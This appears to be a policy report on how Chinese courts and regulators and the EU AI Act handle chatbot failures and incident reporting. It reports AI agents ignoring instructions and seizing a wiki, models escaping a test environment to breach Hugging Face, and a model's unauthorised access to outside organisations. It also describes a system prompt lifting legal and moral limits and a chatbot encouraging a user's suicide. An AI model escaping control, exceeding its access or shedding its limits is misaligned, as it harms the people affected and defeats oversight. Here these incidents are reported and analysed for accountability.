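Journalists can ask regulators about individual cases, but they don't always learn what was done. The Yuhang office told Southern Metropolis Daily what it had done about EchoMe. The Shanghai regulator, which is responsible for Zhumengdao, said on 29 May that it had passed the matter to the department that deals with AI companies. When the newspaper asked again on 14 July, the regulator gave much the same answer.

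### Is it better to correct failures quietly?

One argument for quiet correction is that it is fast. A formal penalty requires officials to establish the facts and choose the right statute, and the company may contest both. In an interview, officials can tell managers to fix the problem. EchoMe was off the app stores within weeks of the newspaper's tests and had not returned by 21 July, which probably cost the company more than a small fine would have. The company was also preparing a new version that would require adults to verify their identity and send younger users to a restricted mode.

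Confidentiality may also make companies more honest. Managers have a reason to volunteer as little as possible if they expect the CAC to publish everything, but they might hand over the logs if they trust the inspectors. Publicizing a fault early could also help other people reproduce it.

When a company corrects problems quietly, however, the public has to trust that the correction worked. Zhumengdao's record gives some reason to doubt it. On 13 July the company announced that it was improving its mode for minors and clearing out vulgar content. The next day Southern Metropolis Daily published tests of ten companion apps. When a reporter using Zhumengdao's minors' mode asked a character to be their partner, the character hesitated, then agreed and told the reporter to announce the relationship to everyone. The app did better at detecting age, and the message "I'm a 12-year-old student" immediately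 brought up an age check.

This does not prove that the earlier interview failed, because that interview concerned vulgar content and the ban on virtual partners for minors took effect only on 15 July. But without the newspaper's test, users would have had only the company's own announcement to rely on. Publicity doesn't always work either. Miaowu Xiaoshouji, another app from the newspaper's spring investigation, still offered many sexualised characters after the companion rules came into force.

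Secrecy also leaves other companies without guidance. Zhang Linghan, who heads an AI law institute at the China University of Political Science and Law, told Southern Metropolis Daily that the hardest part of the companion rules is knowing when a provider must intervene. There is no measurable standard for when a chatbot has induced addiction or when a user's distress requires action. Regulators could develop one case by case by publishing decisions that describe the conversations involved. At present, when a company resolves such a question in an interview with officials, its competitors don't learn the answer.

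The arguments for secrecy are strongest in the first days, before a company has fixed the fault. Article 19 protects state and commercial secrets, privacy and personal information, but it does not require officials to stay silent permanently, so they could later describe a type of failure without identifying the company or its users.

China's national cyber emergency centre has already published the totals and typical problems from a security test of AI products, according to Merits & Tree's September digest. In the 2025 test, 559 security researchers examined 15 products from ten Chinese companies and found 281 weaknesses, 177 of them specific to large models. The typical problems included information leaks and prompts that override a model's instructions. The CAC could use the same format for the failures that chatbot companies report to it, though reports about real users would need more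 care than security flaws found in an organised test.

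## What Chinese courts have decided about harmful or false output

Lawsuits over chatbots reveal details that companies and regulators in China usually do not disclose. A claimant has to show the court what the chatbot wrote, and the provider has to explain what it did to prevent such output. The court then decides who pays for the harm, which a public apology or a correction order does not settle.

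### The campus that did not exist

On 29 June 2025 a man surnamed Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about applying to a university. According to People's Court Daily's *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), the chatbot gave him false information about a campus. When Liang objected, it replied that the campus did exist and offered him 100,000 yuan if the information was wrong. It acknowledged the error only after he supplied admissions information from the university's website, and then suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued the chatbot's operator there for 9,999 yuan.

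The court dismissed the claim, and neither side appealed. The court announced on 29 December 2025 that the judgment was already in force, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), an article by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, who worked from the court's summary because the judgment was not public. Gowling WLG, another law firm, dates the ruling to January 2026.

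The promise of 100,000 yuan was not binding. An AI system is not a legal person, so it can't make a promise of its own, and the court found that it was not acting as the company's agent or messenger. The company had not used the model to convey such an offer or indicated that it would be bound by the model's output. The same reasoning would probably defeat a claim by the user to whom DeepSeek's chatbot offered compensation in June 2025, but it might not protect a shop that had set up its chatbot to offer refunds.

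### Fault-based or strict liability

The Hangzhou court applied the fault-based rule in Article 1165 of the Civil Code because the Interim Measures treat generative AI as a service. Under this rule, a provider pays damages only if it failed to take reasonable care, whereas strict liability, which applies to defective products, would make it pay for harm caused by a defect even if it had been careful.

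The court also gave practical reasons against strict liability, which it said might hold back the industry. It reasoned that a general chatbot has no single purpose and no workable quality standard, that its answers are not usually highly dangerous in themselves, and that the provider can't sufficiently foresee or control them. The point about quality standards is sound, since even the national testing standard doesn't measure how often an ordinary chatbot is wrong. The court's argument about control is weaker, because manufacturers can't foresee every defect either, and a chatbot company is still better placed than its users to find faults and insure against them.

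The court then examined three duties of care.

| Duty | What the provider must do | Finding in Liang's case |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal content | Strictly review toxic, harmful and illegal output | The false campus was an ordinary inaccuracy |
| Warnings | Tell users prominently that answers may be wrong, with specific warnings when major interests are at stake | Met, through notices on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat interface |
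| Reliability | Use the technical measures common in the industry | Met, partly because the chatbot retrieved documents to support its answers |

According to CTILS, the filing and security assessment the company completed before launch also counted in its favour. The court expects more from services for health care, counselling or emotional companionship, so a companion app could not rely on the same precautions.

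Liang would probably have lost under strict liability too. He had no evidence that he had missed a chance to apply or spent money because of the answer, and the court found that the answer had not materially affected his decision. The case is therefore a poor guide to how a court would rule if, say, false medical advice put someone in hospital.

### The lawyer and the invented prison sentence

Li Xiaoliang, the Nanjing lawyer whom Baidu's AI answers described as a convicted criminal, had a much stronger claim. Workers' Daily's *“AI幻觉”一本正经地胡编乱造，侵权责任谁担？* (2026) reports that the invented crime was causing an explosion and that the answer showed a photo of Li in professional dress. According to Legal Daily, Baidu argued that such errors were unforeseeable in a young technology and that it deserved protection as a neutral technology provider.

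The Nanjing Intermediate People's Court disagreed and treated Baidu as the producer and publisher of the answer, because the service had actively combined and processed information and displayed the result. The court held that such a provider has a higher duty to review content and prevent harm.

Baidu had to apologise in writing but did not have to pay the compensation Li wanted, which included 150,000 yuan for lost working time. The court considered that the technology was at an early stage and that Baidu had taken remedial measures. This gives companies some reason to correct false answers even after a complaint becomes a lawsuit. But a written apology is a small burden for a large company, and Li went through two rounds of litigation to get it.

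### A user who published what the chatbot wrote

In March 2026 the Beijing Internet Court held a user liable for a video based on a chatbot's script. China Daily's *Court holds users liable for generated content online* (2026) reported the case on 20 July as part of China's wider action against AI misuse. The video was about a livestreaming host who had died. It claimed the host relied on pills and alcohol, worked 15 hours a day and kept streaming under pressure from the team after a doctor advised rest. The host's agency sued for damage to its reputation.

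The user submitted a screen recording to show that AI had written the script. According to the Beijing Internet Court's *AI生成不是免责事由！发布者未尽核实义务侵害他人名誉权应担责* (2026), the user had asked for a script about the host's illness and death that would encourage people to look after their health. After the first draft, the user asked for details from online reports. The chatbot searched several articles and revised the text, which the user recorded and posted without checking.

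The recording honestly showed how the video came about, but it didn't help the user's defence. The court held that anyone who publishes AI-generated material must verify it as necessary. The user had cited no sources and could not prove the claims about long hours and pressure from the team. Viewers had already criticised the agency in the comments. The court ordered the user to post an apology on their account and pay some compensation. The agency had asked for 30,000 yuan.

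The court's account describes only the user as a defendant, and the court did not divide responsibility between the user and the chatbot's provider. The ruling therefore does not clear the provider. The agency might also have had a claim against the provider, particularly if the chatbot had invented the details rather than copied them from a false article.

### The prosecution of Alien Chat's developers

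Two developers ran the companion app Alien Chat from 2023 until April 2024, when police detained them after a user reported the app. By then it had about 116,000 registered users. More than 24,000 of them had paid a total of 3.63 million yuan in membership fees, according to Yangtse Evening Post's *“国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判* (2026).

Investigators took a random sample of 12,495 chat segments from 150 paying users and classified 3,618 of them, or 29%, as obscene. The obscene segments came from 141 of the 150 users, so they were widespread among paying users. The sample doesn't show how common they were among non-paying users.

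The strongest evidence of intent was in the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before users start chatting. Zhang Yushuo (2026), in *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial*, reports that the developers used it to allow explicit sexual content and to tell the model that morality, ethics and law need not constrain it. The developers had connected the app to foreign models without a security assessment or filing. They reviewed the background stories of the app's characters but did not meaningfully check the conversations.

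In September 2025 the Xuhui District People's Court in Shanghai convicted both developers of producing obscene materials for profit. One received four years in prison and the other 18 months. They appealed, and the Shanghai First Intermediate People's Court held hearings in January and May 2026. On 3 December it issued a final judgment that upheld both sentences but changed the offence to "producing and disseminating" obscene materials for profit, Beijing News reported in *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变* (2026).

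That change may matter to other chatbot companies. Prosecutors had originally charged the developers with dissemination, but the district court chose production instead and accepted that private chats lacked the features of dissemination. If the appeal court decided that sending obscene text to one user at a time is dissemination, a provider could no longer defend itself by arguing that nobody else saw the conversation. But the press reports of 3 December give the new offence without the court's reasons, so the court may have relied on something else, such as the app's rankings of popular characters.

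### Did the model or its users produce the content?

Zhou Xiaoyang, a lawyer for one of the developers, told the South China Morning Post in *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026) that the foreign models of the time were prone to pornographic replies and that users had led the private conversations in a sexual direction. Zhou said the developer had edited the instructions only to make the model more intelligent and better at meeting users' emotional needs, and that it was hard to identify any harm to society. Zhou also thought a warning or an order to make corrections would have been more suitable for a start-up that had not built the underlying model.

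By Zhou's own account, however, the instructions told the model that "explicit sexual content" was "expected", which is hard to explain as an attempt to make it more intelligent. Zhou asked for an experiment to test whether the same instructions would necessarily lead to pornography. A better experiment would compare the model's replies with and without the instructions. If the instructions raised the share of obscene chats from, say, 5% to 29%, the developers would have contributed a great deal to the obscene output, even though most chats remained harmless.

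Yan Erpeng, a law professor at Hainan University, raised a different objection. Yan argued that developers provide a tool and at most help users generate pornography, and questioned why developers should go to prison when nobody has charged the users.

A court in Yuyao, Zhejiang province, rejected a similar argument in a later case. According to Legal Daily's *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026), six people had removed a model's safeguards and sold a service that generated more than 370,000 images. They pointed out that customers chose the characters and typed the instructions. The court replied that customers acted only within a system the defendants had built, and that the defendants had real control over its output. It gave them sentences ranging from three years and one month to three years and ten months, and none appealed.

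The Yuyao court's answer is convincing for a service designed to produce pornography. It would be much less convincing if a determined user had defeated a general chatbot's safeguards, because the provider would have been trying to prevent the output.

### How the rulings compare

| Case | Who was liable | Main reason | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang, Hangzhou | Nobody | The provider had taken reasonable care, and Liang proved no loss | Claim dismissed |
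| Li, Nanjing | The provider | It had compiled and displayed a false accusation | Written apology |
| The host's agency, Beijing | The user | The user published the script without checking it | Apology and compensation |
| Alien Chat, Shanghai | The developers | They had instructed the model to ignore its limits | Prison |

In the Hangzhou, Beijing and Shanghai cases, the courts looked at what each party could reasonably have done. The Hangzhou company could not have checked every answer about every university. The Beijing user could have checked the one script before posting it, and Alien Chat's developers could have left out the instruction about sex. A provider can also be liable for false output if that output is the product it sells. *AI firms penalized for fake product review scheme* (Jiang, 2026) reports that another Hangzhou court ordered two AI providers to pay a social media platform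 100,000 yuan for mass-producing fake endorsements.

These rulings can be reconciled with Article 9 of the Interim Measures, which makes the provider responsible as the producer of content. The producer of a false statement does not have to pay for every error. The Xuhui court cited the Measures when it held Alien Chat's developers responsible as producers, but it also relied on their deliberate changes to the model. Without a requirement like this, any company whose chatbot once wrote an obscene story might face prosecution.

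Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua, reads the Hangzhou ruling as imposing a duty of result for illegal content, which means a provider is at fault as soon as its chatbot generates any. In Cheng's reading, the provider only has to take reasonable measures to ensure accuracy.

The Supreme People's Court has since taken a more lenient approach to defamation and breaches of privacy. Under Article 7 of its *关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见* (2026), which guides courts in AI disputes, a provider is liable if it fails to act promptly after the injured person notifies it. The notice must include preliminary evidence and the person's real identity. A user who maliciously prompts a chatbot to produce the content is also liable. Yicai's *China’s Supreme People's Court Issues First Rules for AI Adjudication* (2026) says that a provider can avoid paying compensation by deleting the content promptly.

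This rule borrows from the "safe harbour" for websites that host other people's posts. It fits Article 9 poorly, because that article treats a chatbot's provider as the producer of its output. Zhou Jiahai, an official at the court, defended the rule in CCTV's *AI生成内容侵权，责任谁来担？最高法发文明确* (2026), saying that providers can't predict, review and block every infringing answer in advance. That is true, but the rule leaves the first victims with little recourse. Suppose a chatbot falsely tells an employer that an applicant is a thief, and the applicant loses the job. If the provider blocks the answer the day after the applicant complains, it may owe the applicant nothing.

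Courts may hold a provider liable even without a notice if it ignored an infringement that it knew or should have known about, according to People's Court Daily's *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026).

### What providers gain from keeping records

Providers have good reason to record their precautions. The Hangzhou company won partly because it could prove what warnings and safeguards it had used. Providers also have reason to log each complaint and when they responded, since a delay can make them liable under the notice rule.

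Records of errors are riskier. An internal report that a chatbot has accused 300 people of crimes could show that the company knew about the problem before the next victim complained. That knowledge would be harder to prove if the company had never counted the errors. The Supreme People's Court has partly addressed this. If a party holds electronic evidence and refuses without good reason to produce it, judges may accept the other side's account of what it would show, as Beijing News's *最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性* (2026) explains. This discourages companies from hiding logs, but it doesn't apply to a count that was never made.

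Judges could reduce this advantage by treating a lack of ordinary monitoring as a sign of carelessness. Article 3 of the court's opinions already directs them to consider how transparent the technology is and what the provider did to prevent harm. Even then, only the court and the other party would see the records. Article 7 requires a provider to stop the infringing output once notified, but not to tell people who have already read the output.

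## What the EU requires when an AI system causes serious harm

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation that applies directly in every member state, requires a company to report an AI failure only if it leads to serious harm. In July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions that required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). The EU duty depends much more on an answer's consequences than on its content, whereas in China a single illegal sentence can trigger a report even if it hurts nobody.

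The EU AI Act has two duties to report serious incidents. Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, which are used in listed sensitive areas such as recruitment or serve as safety components of regulated products. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones, which many well-known chatbots run on. Only the Article 55 duty has much practical effect in December 2026.

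### What applies in December 2026

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of its rules, including Article 73. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect a week before that date. It postponed the main rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

The Omnibus did not change the start date of Article 73, but it postponed Article 6, which determines which systems count as high-risk. Article 73 therefore seems to be in force but to cover no systems until December 2027. The dates below follow the Omnibus and the amended text of the EU AI Act's *Article 113*.

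| Rule | Start date |
|---|---|
| Reports on general-purpose models with systemic risk (Article 55) | 2 August 2025 |
| Fines for the providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 |
| Reports on high-risk systems (Article 73) | 2 August 2026, but only on paper |
| High-risk rules for sensitive uses, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for safety parts of regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

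Many systems will remain exempt from the high-risk rules even after these dates. A recruitment program already on sale when the rules start, for example, will be subject to them only if its design changes significantly. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

The National Law Review warns companies not to mistake the Omnibus for a general pause, and the duties for general-purpose models were not delayed. Descriptions from 2025 that give August 2026 as the start of high-risk reporting are now misleading, including the European Commission's own announcement, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025).

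That announcement accompanied draft guidance on Article 73, which the Commission published on 26 September 2025, almost two months after the Act's deadline. Comments closed on 7 November 2025. The Commission does not appear to have adopted a final version, so the details in the draft remain provisional.

### The four kinds of serious harm

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

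- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives misclassifications, drops in accuracy and unexpected behaviour as examples of incidents or malfunctions, but a company has to report them only if one of the four harms follows.

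Harm to health is serious if, for example, it threatens someone's life or puts them in hospital. The draft also counts a psychological disease as serious harm if it keeps a person from significant life activities. Depression that stopped someone from working might qualify, but being upset for an evening by a chatbot's cruel answer would not.

The infrastructure test is strict because the disruption must be irreversible. The draft's examples include a power substation that would take years to replace and patient records that nobody can restore. A blackout that ended the next morning would probably not qualify, even if it affected a whole city. For property, the draft's test is whether the owner can still use it for its intended purpose, and the loss should exceed 5% of the purchase price.

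The rights category is the hardest to interpret because this part of the definition does not contain the word "serious". On its face, any breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights could count. The Commission's draft guidelines would require reports only for infringements that significantly interfere with rights "on a large scale", a limit that A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025) also highlights. A credit scoring system that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods would qualify. However, the draft is not entirely consistent, because its examples of indirect harm include one person who loses a loan because of an incorrect score, which is hardly a large-scale infringement.

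Indirect harm counts because AI systems often cause damage through a human decision. In one of the draft's examples, a system misreads a medical image, and a doctor who relies on that reading makes a wrong diagnosis that harms the patient. Under the draft, it is enough that there is a reasonable likelihood the harm would not have occurred without the malfunction. The draft excludes harm from wrong and unexpected use, but not from misuse that the provider could reasonably have foreseen.

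Industry has criticised many of these terms as undefined or vague, according to DLA Piper (2025). The draft addresses some of this criticism, but it gives no number for "large scale", so a provider whose system has wrongly rejected 50 people would still have to guess whether that qualifies.

### How Article 73 reporting works

The provider of the high-risk system reports the incident to the market surveillance authority in the country where it occurred. This authority is the national regulator that checks products on the market. If the provider doesn't know where the incident occurred, the draft guidance uses the business location of the deployer, the organisation that was using the system.

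Some reports will instead go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Under the Omnibus, it receives them if the same company or group developed both the system and the general-purpose model behind it, or if the system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. Exceptions include critical infrastructure and many regulated products. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) presents this as part of a wider shift of enforcement to the AI Office. A company will still have one recipient for its reports, whereas Article 14 of China's Interim Measures does not specify one.

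A deployer that notices a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The draft interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the provider doesn't answer within another 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's duties.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires a provider to report a serious incident as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The article also sets final deadlines, which normally start when the provider becomes aware of the incident. The examples in the table are hypothetical, though two adapt cases from the draft guidance.

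| Serious incident | Final deadline | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | An AI fault destroys a substation. |
| Widespread infringement, meaning one that harms people's collective interests in several member states | 2 days | A recruitment system rejects candidates by ethnicity in five countries. |
| Death | 10 days | Software ranks an emergency call too low, and the patient dies. |
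| Any other serious incident | 15 days | A credit scoring system shuts out one city's poorer districts. |

Suppose the provider of the emergency call software hears of the death on 1 March 2028, and on 4 March an engineer begins to suspect that the low ranking delayed the ambulance. The provider must then report at once, because a suspected link is enough when someone has died. It can't delay the report until the final deadline of 11 March while it finishes its analysis, but it may send an incomplete report and complete it later.

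The provider must then investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. Before informing the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The draft mentions software updates, changes to log files and overwritten training data. A provider that wants to fix a fault within the hour can still do so if it tells the authorities first. The rule would be useful for chatbots, because a company that retrains a model and discards the old version may never find out why the old one misbehaved. Article 14 of the Interim Measures contains no such protection for evidence.

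The authority has seven days from the notification to take appropriate measures. National authorities must also immediately inform the Commission of every serious incident, whether or not they have acted. Under the draft, companies should answer the authorities' questions within 24 hours.

Article 73 requires less reporting from companies that already report incidents under other rules. If an AI system is a medical device or a safety component of one, the AI Act requires its provider to report only infringements of fundamental rights, since other rules cover injuries. The draft's example of the misread medical image illustrates indirect causation, but such a case may not lead to an Article 73 report. A similar limit applies to other sensitive uses if the provider has equivalent reporting duties under EU law.

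### Why an ordinary chatbot is usually not high-risk

Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its intended purpose. The listed areas include employment, education, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. A general chatbot that answers questions, writes letters and helps with code isn't intended for any of these in particular, and it isn't a safety component of a product. Article 73 therefore wouldn't normally cover it, even after the high-risk rules start, and even if one of its answers contributed to a death.

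A small change in purpose can bring the same technology under the rules. If the start-up from the earlier sections offered its homework helper in France, the app would probably not be high-risk if it only explained fractions, but it probably would be if it graded pupils for their school reports. Similarly, a bank's chatbot can explain how a mortgage works without becoming high-risk, but the assessment changes if the bank also uses it to decide who gets one.

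The Act has no separate category for companion chatbots. Some might count as high-risk because the list of sensitive uses includes emotion recognition, which the Act defines as inferring emotions from biometric data such as a person's voice or face. A companion app that infers sadness from a user's voice could be high-risk on this basis, but one that infers it from typed messages would not. This distinction makes little sense from the user's point of view, since a typed conversation can reveal just as much.

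### The separate route for the most capable models

Article 55 applies to the model behind a chatbot, whatever the chatbot's purpose, if the model has systemic risk. The Act presumes that it does if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a level that leading chatbot models exceed. Providers of models with systemic risk must "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). They report to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

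The article does not define "undue delay" in days. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025, sets deadlines for the first report. Like Article 73, it allows two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. It adds a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). Each period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved.

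The company must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

The Commission's first list of signatories, from August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the incident rules, and Meta refused to sign. A company that hasn't signed still has the Article 55 duty but must show in another way that it complies. Under Article 2, the Act also applies to companies outside the EU that place models on the EU market (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). DeepSeek or Alibaba would therefore have the same duty for a model with systemic risk that it offered in the EU.

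The model route covers more chatbots than Article 73, but it has weaknesses. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident only for AI systems, and the draft guidance refers model providers to the Code and to separate Commission guidelines. The duty also falls on the model's developer, so if the start-up's homework helper ran on another company's model and seriously harmed a pupil, the start-up would have no Article 55 duty and the developer might never hear of the incident. The Code suggests ways to discover such cases, including monitoring public forums and social media, but a private conversation that harms a child may never be mentioned there.

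### What OpenAI reported in 2026

The first known filing concerned AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, rather than a chatbot's answers. In May 2026 thousands of OpenAI's agents allegedly ignored instructions and took control of a dormant German wiki, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had sent an incident report.

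It is unclear whether OpenAI had to file the report. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points out that nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running and no published account identified a breach of rules protecting fundamental rights. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* adds that nothing was stolen and nobody has shown measurable harm. Hennis suggests that a narrow reading of the law would have looked bad just after OpenAI had said it needed to disclose more. The Code also makes filing easier, because its signatories recognise that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

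The Commission did not say when OpenAI filed the report or under which article, so outsiders can't tell whether the company reported without undue delay. Hennis cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leadership had known about the episode for weeks before saying anything publicly.

A more damaging incident happened in July, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI publicly linked it to its models five days later (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). OpenAI also informed the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

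One could object that Article 55 applies only after a company has placed a model on the market. The Next Web notes that the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an internal research model that OpenAI never released. That objection would not apply to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the incident, if it was already available in the EU. It would also be strange if reporting duties were weakest for the most powerful models during the months when only their developers can use them.

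OpenAI did not file a formal report on another security incident, known as "RubyGems". Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* reported that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. The headline suggests that OpenAI broke the rules, but the article notes that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report. The wiki and RubyGems cases suggest that when an incident is near that threshold, the decision to file depends heavily on the company's own judgment.

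The AI Office sent its first formal information requests to model providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained its enforcement powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of that report, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the requests concerned the Hugging Face breach and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office had found that the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily were insufficient.

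*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. On 24 November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) still had the Commission's questions to the two companies among its main items. None of this coverage mentions a fine. It also doesn't mention any filing about a chatbot that harmed the person talking to it, so the model route remains untested for the kind of misconduct that Chinese regulators mostly deal with.

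### What the public and the victims learn

Both duties require the company to report to the authorities, but neither requires it to tell the public or the people its system has harmed. Data protection law has separate notification rules for leaks of personal data. The public knows about the wiki report because a spokesman answered questions prompted by a journalist's account of the incident.

People can complain to the authorities under Article 85 of the Act, and the AI Office may use its powers in response. But complainants have no access to the incident report a company files under either reporting duty, much as complainants in China have no access to Article 14 reports.

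The EU will be more open about formal decisions. Under the Omnibus, the AI Office must publish its decisions when it finds that a provider of an AI system under its supervision has broken the Act, or when it makes a company's promises binding. Each publication must name the parties and give the main content, including any penalty, while protecting confidential information. This is better than the CAC's September statement, which hid part of a product's name behind asterisks. However, the rule covers only these decisions, so if the AI Office receives a report, asks a few questions and is satisfied with the answers, it doesn't have to publish anything.

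### Fines and other measures

A company that fails to report can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*. The limit is the higher of the two amounts for large companies. It is the lower amount for small and medium-sized companies, and now also for somewhat larger ones with fewer than 750 employees.

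Article 101 sets the same 3% limit on fines for providers of general-purpose models. A provider with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million, several hundred times the maximum under China's amended Cybersecurity Law. Such a fine would be hard to justify for a late report about an incident that may not have met the threshold, but the possibility gives companies a strong reason to report when in doubt.

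The AI Office can also impose daily penalties on companies whose AI systems it supervises, for example if they refuse an inspection. These can reach 5% of average daily turnover, or about €2.7 million a day for the same provider.

The Commission can do more than fine companies. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Regnier said on 11 September that it could require companies to reduce risks and, in extreme cases, "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Regnier also described the Act as "fully enforced". The rules for general-purpose models were, but the EU had postponed the high-risk rules seven weeks earlier.

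### Should companies have to report near misses?

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't. Suppose a chatbot tells a user to take a lethal dose of a common medicine, and a pharmacist notices the mistake in time. Nobody suffers serious harm, so neither Article 73 nor Article 55 requires a report, even though the chatbot could repeat the mistake to someone who doesn't speak to a pharmacist first.

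The Next Web similarly criticizes the Code for setting no clear deadline for reporting a model that behaves in unintended ways but causes no concrete harm. Arnold and Llerena, writing about the Hugging Face breach, also want better requirements for sharing information.

Hennis found that the term "near miss" appears in three of the Code's measures but nowhere in the Act. Signatories must use information about near misses when they identify risks. They must also reassess their safety framework, and update the report on a model, if near misses suggest that the risks are no longer acceptable. The AI Office receives these reports, so it may eventually learn of a near miss from one. But the company decides whether the event was important enough to require an update, and the incident deadlines don't apply.

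The Commission responds in its draft guidance that without a high threshold, authorities could receive a flow of information that requires no action from them. Companies already have overlapping duties under rules on cybersecurity, finance and data protection, and A&O Shearman warns of reporting fatigue. The problem is especially serious for chatbots because a large service may give thousands of answers a day that could have hurt someone in other circumstances.

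The argument is much weaker for near misses in which a model defeats its safeguards or leaves a test environment. These are rarer than bad answers, and the developer usually has to investigate them anyway. The AI Office could ask for a short summary of them every three months and keep the strict deadlines for actual harm. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to report the wiki takeover even though nobody could show any damage.

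## Five chatbot failures under Chinese and EU rules

China is stricter than the EU about some kinds of chatbot misconduct and less strict about others. The five cases below use the rules as of December 2026 and assume that one company runs the chatbot, developed its model and offers both in China and the EU. They also assume that the model is capable enough to count as having systemic risk under the EU AI Act, and that the company has signed the EU's voluntary code of practice. These assumptions make the EU look stricter, because many smaller chatbot companies have no duty to report there.

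### An insult during a coding task

A user asks for help with a bug, and the chatbot calls the request stupid and tells the user to get lost, much as Tencent's Yuanbao did in January 2026.

In China the company probably has to report a chatbot that insults a user. The insult may not be illegal content under the Interim Measures, but the older deep synthesis rules also cover "negative" content, and abuse probably qualifies. The company would have to report promptly to the cyberspace administration, though the rules set no deadline in hours. If the user complains, the company must tell them the outcome, but it doesn't have to tell anyone else. The most likely penalty for failing to report is a warning or an order to make corrections, but this is a guess because none of the published enforcement cases involves an insult.

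In the EU, the company has no duty to report, because a coding assistant is not a high-risk system and an insult does not normally cause the serious mental harm that the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) covers. This would be true even if the assistant's insults briefly upset 10,000 users.

### A false accusation against a lawyer

Suppose the chatbot tells an employer that a lawyer applying for a job once served three years in prison. The lawyer has no criminal record.

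Chinese law expressly protects reputation, so the company must stop the output, correct the model and report to the authorities. The lawyer learns the outcome only if they complain. Nobody has to tell the employer that the answer was false, although that notice would help the lawyer most. The lawyer could also sue, but a Nanjing lawyer who won a similar case against Baidu got only a written apology.

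The EU result is harder to predict. The Code gives companies 15 days to report an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, and it sets no minimum number of victims. EU data protection law requires companies to keep personal data accurate, and data protection is a fundamental right. Read literally, these rules could therefore require a company to report a single invented conviction. The draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) would count only large-scale infringements, but it covers high-risk systems and expressly excludes the separate reporting duty for general-purpose models.

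The AI Office is unlikely to want a report every time a chatbot makes a false statement about a named person, and most companies would probably not send one. A company would find it much harder to justify not reporting a fault that made its chatbot falsely say a thousand people had criminal records.

### A companion chatbot and a suicide

A man talks to a companion chatbot every night for two months. It agrees with him that life is pointless. When he writes that he has decided to kill himself, it encourages him, and he dies.

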